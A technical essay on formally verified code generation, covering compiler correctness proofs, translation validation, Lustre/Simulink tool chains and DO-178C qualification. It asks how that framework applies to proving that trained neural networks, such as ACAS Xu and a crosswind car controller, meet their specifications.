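# Verified code generation as a template for checking that a trained model implements its specification, and where the comparison fails

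## What it means to preserve a model's meaning, and what a trained network is

In verified code generation, the tool that writes a program comes with a mathematical proof that the program behaves as the tool's input prescribes. This matters most in safety-critical software such as avionics, where engineers prove properties of their source code and need those properties to hold in the executable. Without such a proof, as Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, a faulty compiler can silently turn a correct source program into an incorrect executable, so that properties proved of the source no longer hold for the program that runs.

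Neural networks have begun to take over some of the work that such software does. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, mention cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots. Engineers who install a network in such a system would like the same proof they had before, that the component does what its specification requires. How much of the older method they can reuse depends on a few definitions.

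### Source models, generators and semantics

A source model describes a system in terms that suit its designer. It may be a diagram of data types, a block diagram of a control law or a program in a high-level language. A code generator, such as a compiler, is a deterministic program that turns a source model into code. Gene-Auto, the generator behind *From Design to Implementation* (2013), takes control models drawn in the graphical tool Simulink and converts them in separate stages, first to a system model and then to a code model close to languages such as C or Ada.

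Stenzel, Moebius and Reif (2015), in *Formal verification of QVT transformations for code generation*, work through a smaller case, generating Java from a diagram of three classes in UML, a standard notation for software design. Each UML class becomes one Java class, and each attribute becomes a field with methods to read and set it. Written rules carry out these steps and record which source element produced which target element, so an engineer can trace any Java field back to its attribute. One rule translates unbounded UML integers into bounded Java integers. The engineer accepts this knowing that only small numbers will occur, which shows that even a carefully built generator may preserve meaning only within limits that somebody has to state.

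The semantics of a program or model is its exact mathematical meaning, which specifies the outputs it gives for each input. The model and the program generated from it both need a semantics for the claim that they behave alike to be true or false. *Verified System Development with the AutoFocus Tool Chain* (2012) argues that automatic code generation only makes sense if the program behaves as the model does, so the builders of its C generator must show that the translation preserves the semantics. The paper also notes that some approaches define the model's meaning as whatever the generated code does. Preservation then holds by definition, so it shows nothing about whether the generator is correct. The same problem arises when a neural network's own behaviour is the standard for judging it.

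With a semantics on each side, semantics preservation fits on one line. Write gen(m) for the code that the generator produces from model m. Then

for every model m and every input i: run(m, i) = run(gen(m), i).

The claim covers every input, so ordinary testing, which only samples inputs, cannot establish it. It also covers every model, so it is a claim about the generator, and a single proof applies to programs nobody has written yet.

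Real compilers need a weaker condition than this formula. Leroy's definition applies only when the compiler produces code, not when it reports an error, so a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, so compiled code must show one of the behaviours the source allows, but not necessarily all of them. Leroy also exempts source programs that can "go wrong", for instance by dividing by zero. If source and target are both deterministic and the source cannot go wrong, the original formula is enough.

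A translation can also have a weaker property, which will matter more for networks than for compilers: it preserves a specification but not necessarily the program's behaviour. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a source program that is required to print a prime number and prints 7, while the compiled program prints 11. The compiled program still meets the specification, but its behaviour has changed. A translation that preserves behaviour, by contrast, preserves every specification that the source meets. With the weaker property, somebody may have to redo the proof when the specification changes. Under either property, showing that the source met its specification takes a separate proof.

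### A trained network as a function

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and applies a simple function f to each result. It computes f(Ax + b), where the table A holds the weights and the list b holds the constants, or biases. A common choice for f is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the network is a composition of functions.

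*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three middle units and one output. The middle units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) equals x₂, the total is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This proves that the network computes the maximum for every pair of real numbers, and the proof is easy because each unit has an identifiable role in the calculation.

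Bollig compares it with a network of the same shape whose weights include 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. This second network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Anyone shown only those three results would guess that it approximates the maximum, but it is wrong on every pair of negative numbers. The weights in its last layer are all positive, the added constant is 0.07, and ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the network can never return less than 0.07. For (−5, −3), it returns exactly 0.07 instead of −3.

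Trained networks tend to resemble the second of these more than the first. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the standard account of how their weights come about. Training starts from a set of example pairs, each an input with the desired output, and from weights that are small random numbers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. Gradient descent then computes in which direction a small change of each weight would reduce the loss and moves the weights that way, over and over:

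new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

The usual version of gradient descent estimates the gradient from a sample of the training examples at each step. Training stops when the loss on those examples falls below some threshold, or when the loss on a separate set of validation examples has fallen far enough. Neither criterion tests the network on inputs outside the training and validation sets.

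After training, a network's weights stay fixed, and running it means doing the multiplications, additions and comparisons in order. The trained network is therefore a deterministic function. What it computes is precisely defined, although it is fair to call it a black box in the sense that people have trouble understanding it. Bollig observes that networks, like programs, follow a precise sequence of instructions and so can in principle be formally verified. Feed-forward networks are in one respect easier to verify than C programs, because they have no loops and no memory to corrupt, and they always finish.

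### Where the difference lies

The right-hand side of the preservation equation still applies to neural networks, but the way a network is produced creates a problem. In the Java example, a rule links each field to an attribute. Gradient descent has no such rule. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce a total error over many examples, and no step turns a clause of the specification into a particular unit. Daggitt and colleagues say this distinguishes the network from the conventional software around it. The software has parts with names and meanings, such as distance and velocity, while the network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition".

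Recent work makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of being a network. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks directly from plain-language specifications, with no data and no gradient descent. They proved 12 of the 15 exact on every input of a stated domain, in the 32-bit arithmetic the networks run in. One of these checks card numbers, and its proof covers all 10¹⁶ possible digit strings. Another names the day of the week for a date. At first its answers were all off by one day because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, and correcting that constant fixed the network. We could not expect to repair a trained network this way, because no single weight in it is likely to hold such a constant.

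*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports something similar for networks that play games. In one network, only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, and the language model that wrote the network described each feature before setting the weights. In networks trained the ordinary way, by contrast, the functions of individual components are "almost impossible to disentangle".

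A network can therefore be as orderly as generated code, but the usual way of finding the weights destroys that order. The evidence comes from tasks that suit this approach, since checksums and calendars have exact rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. Several of their proofs also work by running the network on every possible input, which would work equally well for a trained network if the domain were small enough.

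### Three questions about a "verified" network

When someone says that a network has passed verification, they might mean any of three things, and a network can pass in one sense and fail in another. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) separate the corresponding problems in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

A verified network can still behave badly if its specification is inadequate. The oldest benchmark in the field concerns a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. One of its properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. A network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy this property. A solver cannot detect the problem because it checks only whether the network satisfies the property it is given. For many tasks, there is not even a candidate specification. Bollig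 remarks that if we could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network to recognise one.

Whether the network satisfies the specification is a mathematical question about a fixed function. Bollig's second network, for example, does not satisfy the specification "compute the maximum". A network verifier addresses only this question. It is a solver that searches for either a proof covering every input in a region or a counterexample.

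A running program may not compute exactly the network that was verified, because verifiers commonly treat the weights and sums as real numbers, while computers round them. In rounded arithmetic a + (b + c) can differ from (a + b) + c, so the order of the additions may change the output. One network certified by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which finds distances in a maze, is exact in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, with the same specification and intended weights, it starts to give wrong answers once it runs for 684 steps. Cordeiro and colleagues find that most publications on network verification assume that a guarantee about the version of the network given to the verifier also holds for the original implementation.

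### The comparison to be tested

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* described training as compilation, with the dataset and the network's architecture as source code and the final network as the binary. The comparison fits how people now build software, but a proof needs a different source. A dataset is a finite list of examples, and a network can reproduce all of them and still misbehave on every other input. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness, which requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. This requirement concerns inputs that the dataset does not contain, so data alone cannot teach it.

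The version worth testing therefore puts the specification in the place of the source, the training procedure in the place of the generator and the trained network in the place of the generated code. If the specification is a reference function s, one that the network is meant to reproduce, the preservation equation becomes

for every specification s and every permitted input i: |s(i) − N(i)| ≤ ε, where N is the network that training produced for s,

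and ε is the tolerance, the largest difference still acceptable. If the specification is a property and not a function, the requirement is that N has the property, which corresponds to the prime-number kind of preservation.

This proposal already departs from verified code generation, because it requires only approximate equality. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a neural compiler whose executable is a block of learned parameters, and it too claims only that the output is approximately equal to that of the intended function. The result of training also depends on more than the specification, which would count as a fault in a code generator. It varies with the examples, the order in which they arrive, the random starting weights and even the machine. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when the same training run was repeated on different platforms.

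Researchers nonetheless aim for something close to verified code generation. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, discusses translating a specification into the loss function that training minimises, and proving that translation sound, as a step towards "a form of a certified machine learning compiler". Such a proof would cover the translation, but it would not show that gradient descent reaches a network that satisfies the specification. There is little theory even for compilers that turn programs into networks by fixed rules. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) observes that no existing account of compiler correctness settles what it would mean for such a compiler to be right or wrong.

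An engineer who wants the guarantee anyway, say for a small network that steers a car in a crosswind, must first write the specification in a form that a solver can use. They then set a tolerance based on how much error the rest of the system can absorb. Next, they choose between proving once that the training procedure always yields a network that meets the specification, as in a compiler proof, and checking each trained network separately. Finally, they carry out the proof or check, and the result must hold for the program deployed on the actual hardware, including the effects of rounding.

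## How a code generator is proved correct

A correctness proof for a code generator has four parts, whether the generator handles simple arithmetic or most of C. Whoever writes the proof defines a semantics for the source language and another for the target language, defines a relation between the states of the source and target programs, and shows that every step preserves the relation. Leroy traces the method to a 1967 proof about a compiler, small enough to fit on a page, that translates arithmetic expressions for a stack machine. A computer checked that proof in 1972.

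### A compiler small enough to prove by hand

Take expressions built from whole numbers and variables by subtraction and multiplication. Their semantics is a function eval, which computes the value of an expression once the variables have values:

eval(n) = n, for a number n

eval(x) = the current value of x, for a variable x

eval(a − b) = eval(a) − eval(b)

eval(a · b) = eval(a) · eval(b)

The target is a machine with a stack, a pile of numbers of which instructions touch only the top. The instruction "push n" puts the number n on top, and "load x" puts the value of x there. "Subtract" takes off the top two numbers and puts back the lower one minus the upper one. "Multiply" does the same with their product. The compiler has one rule for each kind of expression:

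comp(n) = push n

comp(x) = load x

comp(a − b) = comp(a), then comp(b), then subtract

comp(a · b) = comp(a), then comp(b), then multiply

For x1 − 2·x0 these rules produce five instructions. With x0 = 1 and x1 = 3 they run as follows.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|
| load x1 | 3 |
| push 2 | 3, 2 |
| load x0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| multiply | 3, 2 |
| subtract | 1 |

The source expression has the value 3 − 2·1 = 1, so the two sides agree. But agreement in one case doesn't prove the compiler correct. Suppose comp(a) and comp(b) were swapped in the rule for subtraction. At x0 = 1 and x1 = 2, the faulty code would still return the right answer, 0, because 2 − 2 is the same in either order. At x0 = 1 and x1 = 3, it would return −1 instead of 1.

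The proof must show that, for every expression e, all values of its variables, and every stack s, running comp(e) on s leaves s unchanged except for eval(e) added on top. It uses induction on the expression, establishing the claim first for the simplest expressions and then for larger ones, assuming it holds for their parts.

If e is a number n, the code is "push n", which puts n on top of s, and eval(n) is n. A variable works the same way. If e is a − b, then for any starting stack s, comp(a) leaves s with eval(a) on top, by assumption. Next, comp(b) runs on this taller stack. The assumption about b holds for every stack, so comp(b) puts eval(b) on top of eval(a). "Subtract" then replaces those two numbers with eval(a) − eval(b), which is the definition of eval(a − b). The case of a · b differs only in the last instruction. Every expression is built from numbers and variables in finitely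 many of these steps, so the claim holds for all expressions.

The induction works only because the claim covers every stack. A claim about the empty stack alone would be true, and would be all that a user of the compiler cares about, but the induction would fail at comp(b), which never starts from an empty stack. People who verify compilers spend much of their effort finding a claim strong enough to prove by induction. With the swapped rule, the proof would fail in the case of a − b, because the machine would end with eval(b) − eval(a).

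The proof also implicitly assumes that the machine's numbers are the same as the source's. This fails for large values if the source's integers are unbounded and the machine's are not, as in the UML example. Leroy avoids the mismatch by writing machine arithmetic into the source semantics, which specifies the size of each data type and the result of an overflow even where the C standard does not.

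### Programs that loop, and CompCert

A control program may run for as long as the machine has power, so it may have no final value to compare. Its correctness can instead be proved by a simulation proof, which compares executions step by step. A program's state consists of its current place in the code, its variables and its memory, which together determine what it does next. The proof defines a relation between source states and target states. It then shows that whenever the source takes a step from a state related to the target's, the target can take a sequence of steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a state related to the source's new one. If the starting states are also related, the programs' states stay related and their inputs and outputs match for as long as they run.

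The difficulty is choosing the relation, as a middle stage of a compiler shows. Compilers first write code as if the processor had unlimited registers, and a later stage, register allocation, assigns these "temporaries" to real registers or memory slots. The running example might become t1 := 2·x0, then t2 := x1 − t1, then return t2. Nothing reads t1 after the second instruction, so both temporaries can share one register. Leroy's relation requires a temporary to match its assigned location only if the program may still read that temporary. A relation that required every temporary to match would fail here even though the code is correct. With x0 = 1 and x1 = 3, the shared register holds 1 after the second instruction, while t1 in the source state is still 2. With Leroy's relation, the remaining cases are routine.

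Leroy calls the general technique a simulation diagram, and the version that starts from the source program's steps is usually known as forward simulation. It shows that the compiled code can do whatever the source does. An engineer wants the converse, that the compiled code does nothing else. This follows because the machine code is deterministic. It has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, which must be the one constructed in the proof. Leroy prefers forward simulation because the proof can follow the execution of the source, which is much easier than reasoning back from machine code.

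CompCert, the compiler that Leroy describes, applies the method to a large subset of C and originally produced assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. Its verified parts are programs in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, in which people write proofs and a small kernel rechecks each one. The theorem reads:

for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B other than an error: if comp(S) = C and S behaves as B, then C behaves as B.

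A behaviour here records whether the program ends or runs forever, and its input and output operations in order. The formula includes the two earlier exemptions, for programs that the compiler rejects and for programs that go wrong. Leroy also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the program's earlier outputs determine its next inputs. A behaviour does not include running time, so the theorem does not cover it.

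CompCert works in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Each language has its own semantics, and each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. These proofs combine into a proof for the whole compiler because preservation is transitive. If the first pass preserves behaviour from S to I, and the next from I to C, the two together preserve it from S to C. Leroy found it convenient to have many languages that differ only slightly, since the relations used to prove small passes correct are manageable.

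The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 76% were proof and 14% the compiler itself. The human effort required is probably falling. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, a programming agent, developed the correctness proof for one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler from Rocq's own language to C. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the results, but seldom had to help with the reasoning. The agent could follow the technique of an existing proof for a related pass. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so people need not trust the agent, but they still need to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.

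### From block diagrams to assembly

Engineers who design controllers often work with block diagrams rather than C. Lustre is a textual language for such diagrams and the ancestor of SCADE, an industrial tool for software such as fly-by-wire controls. A Lustre program is a set of equations between streams, endless sequences of values with one value per clock cycle. In *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre*, Bourke, Brun and colleagues present Vélus, which translates these equations into the subset of C where CompCert's proof begins.

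One of their examples keeps a running total. In each cycle the output n is the previous total c plus an increment, except that n takes a given initial value at the start or after a reset. The stream c is n delayed by one cycle, with 0 in front. If the initial value is 0 and the increments are 0, 2, 4 and −2, then n runs 0, 2, 6, 4 and c runs 0, 0, 2, 6. The generated program replaces the streams with a memory cell and a function that it calls once per cycle. The natural relation between the streams and the program is that the cell holds c(i) at the start of cycle i. During the cycle the function computes n(i) and stores it in the cell. Since n(i) is by definition c(i + 1), the relation holds again when the next cycle begins.

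Bourke, Brun and colleagues prove the whole chain correct by joining their proof to CompCert's. Their theorem covers only runs for which the source semantics assigns an output, so it leaves implicit the condition that no run-time error occurs. For example, a program that divides 42 by a countdown from 3 has no output at all under that semantics once the countdown reaches 0. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet make the condition explicit in *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler*. They prove that if the compiler accepts the program, the inputs have the right types and no run-time error occurs, then output streams exist that agree with the source equations, and the assembly program forever alternates between reading the next inputs and writing the corresponding outputs.

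An engineer can often rule out errors without further proof. Vélus runs a simple check that the program never converts floating-point numbers to integers, divides integers only by constants other than 0 and −1, and shifts bits only by constants smaller than the word size. If the program passes, a further theorem guarantees that the generated code is correct for all well-typed inputs. A program that fails the check may still be free of errors, but the engineer then has to show this.

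### Testing the proved compiler against the others

These theorems are about mathematical models of C and of processors, so their value on real machines needs separate evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) supplied the best-known evidence in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool Csmith writes random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its global variables when it finishes. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums, so no one needs to know the right answer in advance. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually indicates which.

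The comparison is valid only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may choose. Csmith analyses each program as it writes it and adds run-time checks, so that the program either avoids these behaviours or gives the same result whatever the compiler chooses.

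In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. All the compilers, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Many of the bugs were in optimisations whose safety check was wrong. For example, one version of LLVM simplified "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", although the first condition is true for x = 0 and the second is false. The safety check allowed this because it compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which made −3 the larger. Proving the optimisation correct would have required proving that 0 is less than −3 as signed numbers, which is false.

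CompCert also had bugs, and the study is valuable because it shows where they were. One function tested whether −1 is at most 0 or 1 and should have returned 1, but CompCert compiled it into code that returned 0. This error and five like it came from the front end, which had no proof, and the main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of it. In two other cases, CompCert generated an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit, and the assembler caught the mistake. After about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

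The result is strong, but Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which is most of what a typical neural network does, so its findings are little evidence about that kind of code. Testing had also made the ordinary compilers much better. By version 2.8, LLVM's rate of wrong-code errors on a million random programs was down to 0.0002%. But testing could not provide a reason to expect that the next, unusual program would be compiled correctly.

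Bugs found later fit the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews them and places none in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints assembly instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) gives a subtler example, in which the formal description of two pseudo-instructions did not record that they overwrite certain registers, so even a flawless proof would describe a processor slightly different from the real one.

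Leroy's list of what must still be trusted includes the semantics of both languages, the parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running compiler, and Coq itself. Leroy considers the semantics perhaps the most delicate item, because a formal definition has to agree with the C that people write. Expert review and testing can give reasonable confidence that it does, and another approach is to prove that it fits independently developed definitions. Industrial users plan around these limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a platform that generates C from function block diagrams, where engineers compile the result with CompCert and strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

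### Three places for the proof

CompCert's main proof is about the generator. Such a proof takes a great deal of work but covers every program, though any change to the generator may require new proof. The alternative is to check each output instead. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel describe a validation phase that runs after each compilation and establishes that the output correctly implements its source. They stress that this phase must be fully automatic, because nobody will write a proof after every compilation.

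A validator might run the stack code's five instructions with symbols in place of numbers. The stack would hold x1, then x1 and 2, then x1, 2 and x0, then x1 and 2·x0, and finally x1 − 2·x0. The validator would compare this final entry with the source expression, regardless of how the compiler produced the code. If an optimising compiler had replaced 2·x0 with x0 + x0, the validator would need a rule that the two are equal, or it would reject correct code. Some false rejections are unavoidable, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent.

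Translation validation requires trusting the validator instead of the compiler, but the validator can also be proved correct. If it has been proved to accept only correct translations, then a wrapper that runs any compiler, outputs the code if the validator accepts it, and otherwise reports an error is itself a verified compiler. Leroy uses this construction in CompCert to assign registers, which amounts to colouring a graph so that neighbours never share a colour. The colouring heuristic is hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unproved version, and a small proved checker then confirms that no two conflicting temporaries share a location. If the check fails, compilation stops.

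In proof-carrying code, as Leroy explains, the producer ships the program with a certificate, a proof that the program satisfies some specification, and the recipient runs a checker on both. The certificate need not mention the source program. For the stack code, the specification might be that no instruction ever takes a number from an empty stack, and the certificate could be the list of stack heights 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The checker confirms that each "push" or "load" raises the height by one, and that each operation finds at least two numbers and lowers the height by one. The recipient has to trust the checker and the semantics behind it, but not the producer or the compiler. However, the recipient learns less, because the certificate establishes only that no instruction takes a number from an empty stack, and the code could satisfy that while wrongly computing x1 + 2·x0.

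Dieumegard, Toom and Pantel (2016) combine these ideas in *Block Library Driven Translation Validation for Dataflow Models in Safety Critical Systems*, where they check C code that Gene-Auto generates from Simulink models. Their example is a block that delays a signal by a fixed number of cycles. In their formal specification of the block, the output is the oldest stored value, and after each cycle the stored values move up one place and the new input is added at the end. For a delay of two cycles, their extended version of Gene-Auto then inserts the matching conditions into the C code as annotations. The tool Frama-C turns the code and annotations into logical formulas, which automatic solvers prove in a few seconds.

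The generator also supplies an extra annotation for the loop that shifts the stored values, a statement that stays true on every pass. The solver has to prove this annotation before using it, so an error in it can make the proof fail but cannot let wrong code pass. If the generator also wrote the conditions that define correctness, a fault in it could weaken them, so Dieumegard and colleagues propose a separate tool to derive them from the block specifications. They had not built it at the time. Their checks cover the code of each block but not yet the requirements on the whole model. A user also has to trust that the block specifications match what Simulink does, and even this simple block has 144 configurations in the full specification.

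### UML-type models and industrial qualification

In model-driven development the source is often a diagram without an agreed formal meaning. Stenzel and colleagues, whose generator turns UML class diagrams into Java, point out that there is no universal notion of correctness for such translations. Their diagrams contain attributes but no methods to read or set them, so the generator adds these methods, which have no source behaviour to preserve. They aim to prove, for all input diagrams, that the generated Java is type-correct, that each UML class yields one Java class, and that reading an attribute after setting it returns the value just set. Their proofs are about the generator, as CompCert's are, but they establish a list of properties rather than equivalence with the source.

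State machines have a clearer meaning, which allows a fuller comparison. In *Modular Indirect Push-button Formal Verification of Multi-threaded Code Generators*, Wijs and Wiłkowski validate the translation of communicating state machines into Java programs in which each machine becomes a thread. One automatic check looks for a bisimulation between the control flow of each machine and that of its thread, which is a relation under which each side can match every step of the other. Another check proves that the Java method for each transition changes the variables as the model prescribes. The locks that keep threads from interfering come from a library that the group verified once, in earlier work.

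They applied this to 50 models, the largest of which became 12,157 lines of Java with ten threads. Comparing control flow took at most half a second per model, and checking the methods took up to several minutes. This method also requires some trust, because the steps that bring model and code into a comparable form were proved correct only on paper, and the implementation left out parts of the modelling language, such as message channels.

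Aviation mostly relies on a different kind of assurance, called qualification. Under DO-178C, the standard that authorities use to approve airborne software, and its supplement on tools, DO-330, a company can qualify a code generator. Users may then skip some of the reviews and tests they would otherwise perform on the generated code. *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (Taft, 2016) describes the process at the most demanding level for QGen, the successor to Gene-Auto. The developers write requirements for every translation rule in a mix of English and pseudocode. For a block that limits a signal, the requirement gives the exact pattern: return the lower limit if the input is below it, the upper limit if the input is above it, and otherwise the input. Reviewers check the requirements, and test cases then compare the behaviour of the generated code with a Simulink simulation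 of the same model.

QGen had about 100,000 lines, half of them handwritten, and Taft suggests estimating $50 a line at this level of assurance. The requirements resemble the rules of a compiler proof, with one case per construct. But there is no proof that the rules preserve meaning, or that the program follows them on untested inputs. The simulator is the standard of correctness, so users trust both it and the choice of tests. Qualification is still a useful precedent for an engineer with a trained network, because regulators already accept strong evidence short of proof if someone has written down what the tool should do.

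### What the proof depends on

Four features of code generation made these proofs possible, and each does a particular job.

The proof requires a source with a formal meaning. Here eval defines that meaning, and the proof compares the stack code against it. When a source has no formal meaning, as is often the case with UML diagrams, researchers check selected properties of the output instead.

The source also has a structure that the generator follows. The small compiler has four rules, and its proof has one case for each, which is how a finite proof covers infinitely many expressions. CompCert has far more rules, but its proofs take apart the source program, or its execution, in the same way. If the generator ignored how the source was put together, the assumption about the parts would not help prove the whole correct.

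The proof shows that the compiled code's result agrees exactly with the expression's value. Suppose instead that each "load" in the example could return a value off by as much as ε. The result of x1 − 2·x0 could then be off by as much as 3ε, and the error in a product of two variables would also depend on their values. The simple claim "eval(e) is on top" would have to become an error bound that varies by expression. Errors could also add up across passes. Because equality is transitive, exact passes can be chained without any loss of accuracy, but fourteen passes that each keep the output within ε guarantee only that the final output is within 14ε.

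Finally, the generator is deterministic, and a proof in Coq treats it as a mathematical function with one output for each source program. Random choices would not rule out a proof, but the theorem would have to hold for every possible choice. Determinism matters only when the proof is about the generator. CompCert's graph colouring could be randomised without changing the guarantee, because the checker examines only the result.

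Checking a generator's outputs places fewer requirements on the generator than proving it correct, and using certificates places the fewest. The producer may find the program by any means, including trial and error, as long as the program has the required property and the checker can follow the proof. Researchers have also applied certificates to trained networks. But the checker still needs a formal statement of what the program must do, and for a network, somebody has to write that statement first.

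## Writing the specification and deciding how close is close enough

A specification for a trained network is usually a reference function for the network to reproduce, a property relating its inputs to its outputs, or a requirement on the whole system, from which someone still has to derive a property of the network. A reference function is the closest of these to a source program. But the requirement on the system ultimately matters most, because any controller that keeps the car on the road is acceptable, whatever function it computes.

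### Reference functions, properties and system requirements

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system behind the oldest benchmark in network verification, had a reference function from the start. Its designers computed a large lookup table of advice in advance, and the neural networks came later, to save memory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes 45 small networks that compress the table by a factor of 1,000, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. An engineer can use the table to look up what a network should return, but a network that matches the table also reproduces any mistakes in it.

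When there is no reference function, engineers write properties. Some come from knowledge of the task, such as the rule about when ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict". Others need no such knowledge. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness around a chosen input a as

for every input x with ‖x − a‖ ≤ r: ‖N(x) − N(a)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars measure distance and r and δ are small constants. Robustness compares the network only with itself, so nobody has to know the right output at a. For the same reason, it is weak as a specification: a network that returned the same output for every input would be perfectly robust.

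Properties of a single run can also fail to capture the system's purpose. ACAS Xu exists to prevent collisions, and a collision results from a series of advisories and how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran therefore tested the requirement itself, working backwards. They began with every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no time left before they lose vertical separation. For each one, they computed the states that could have led to it one second earlier, and kept those in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. A chain of states that reaches that distance is a complete encounter ending in a near collision.

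To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran rounded each state before running the network on it. When the rounded system failed, they refined the rounding until they found encounters in which the original networks also led to a collision. These collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. With stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they showed that the rounded system was safe. Researchers had spent years verifying properties of single runs of these networks, but that work could not have ruled out the collisions.

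### The car controller and its tolerance

An engineer can avoid this problem by starting from the system requirement and working out what the network must do to meet it. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the conventional software around it and W a model of the physical world. The goal is a safety requirement Φ on all of this. They look for a property ψ of the network alone that splits the proof in two:

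ψ(N), and

for every function f: if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

A network verifier proves the first part. The second part doesn't involve weights or layers, so a person can prove it in a proof assistant, as with any other control software. It holds for every function with the property ψ, so if the engineer retrains the network, only the first part needs a new proof. This is the same kind of preservation as in the prime-number example, since two networks that both satisfy ψ may behave differently, and the system is safe with either.

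The small car in a crosswind shows where ψ comes from. Boyer, Green and Moore posed the problem in 1990 for an ordinary control program. A car drives along a straight road, and at every time step a sensor measures its distance from the centre line. The controller receives the new reading x0 and the previous reading x1, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The requirement Φ is that the car never leaves the road. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, give the road a width of 6, so the car has to stay within 3 of the centre line. Their model of the car has four update rules:

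new wind speed = wind speed + wind shift

new position = position + velocity + new wind speed

new reading = new position + sensor error

new velocity = velocity + N(new reading, previous reading)

A good control law for this car is x1 − 2·x0, the expression that the stack code in the compiler example computed. Suppose the car was at 1 and is now at 2. It is drifting by 1 per step, so without a correction it would next be at 3. The law returns 1 − 4 = −3, which brings the car back to the centre.

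The network only has to come close to this law. Let d be its deviation, so that N(x0, x1) = x1 − 2·x0 + d. Let p be the car's previous position and p′ its present one, and let e and e′ be the sensor errors in the two readings, so that x1 = p + e and x0 = p′ + e′. In the last step the car moved by p′ − p, which was its velocity plus the wind speed. In the next step it will move by the same amount, plus the controller's correction and the new wind shift s:

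next position = p′ + (p′ − p) + N(x0, x1) + s

= 2p′ − p + (p + e) − 2(p′ + e′) + d + s

= s + e − 2e′ + d.

Both positions cancel, leaving only the wind shift, the two sensor errors and the network's deviation. The distance from the centre is therefore at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + |d|, or 1.75 + |d|, which is less than 3 whenever |d| is less than 1.25. The property ψ is

for all x0 and x1 between −3.25 and 3.25: |N(x0, x1) − (x1 − 2·x0)| < 1.25.

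The range of readings comes from the same calculation. A car within 3 of the centre produces a reading within 3.25, so ψ also covers the network's next input. If the car starts in the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity, its first position is at most 1 from the centre, and by induction it stays on the road at every later step. The specification doesn't need to cover a reading of 5, because the proof shows that the network will never receive one.

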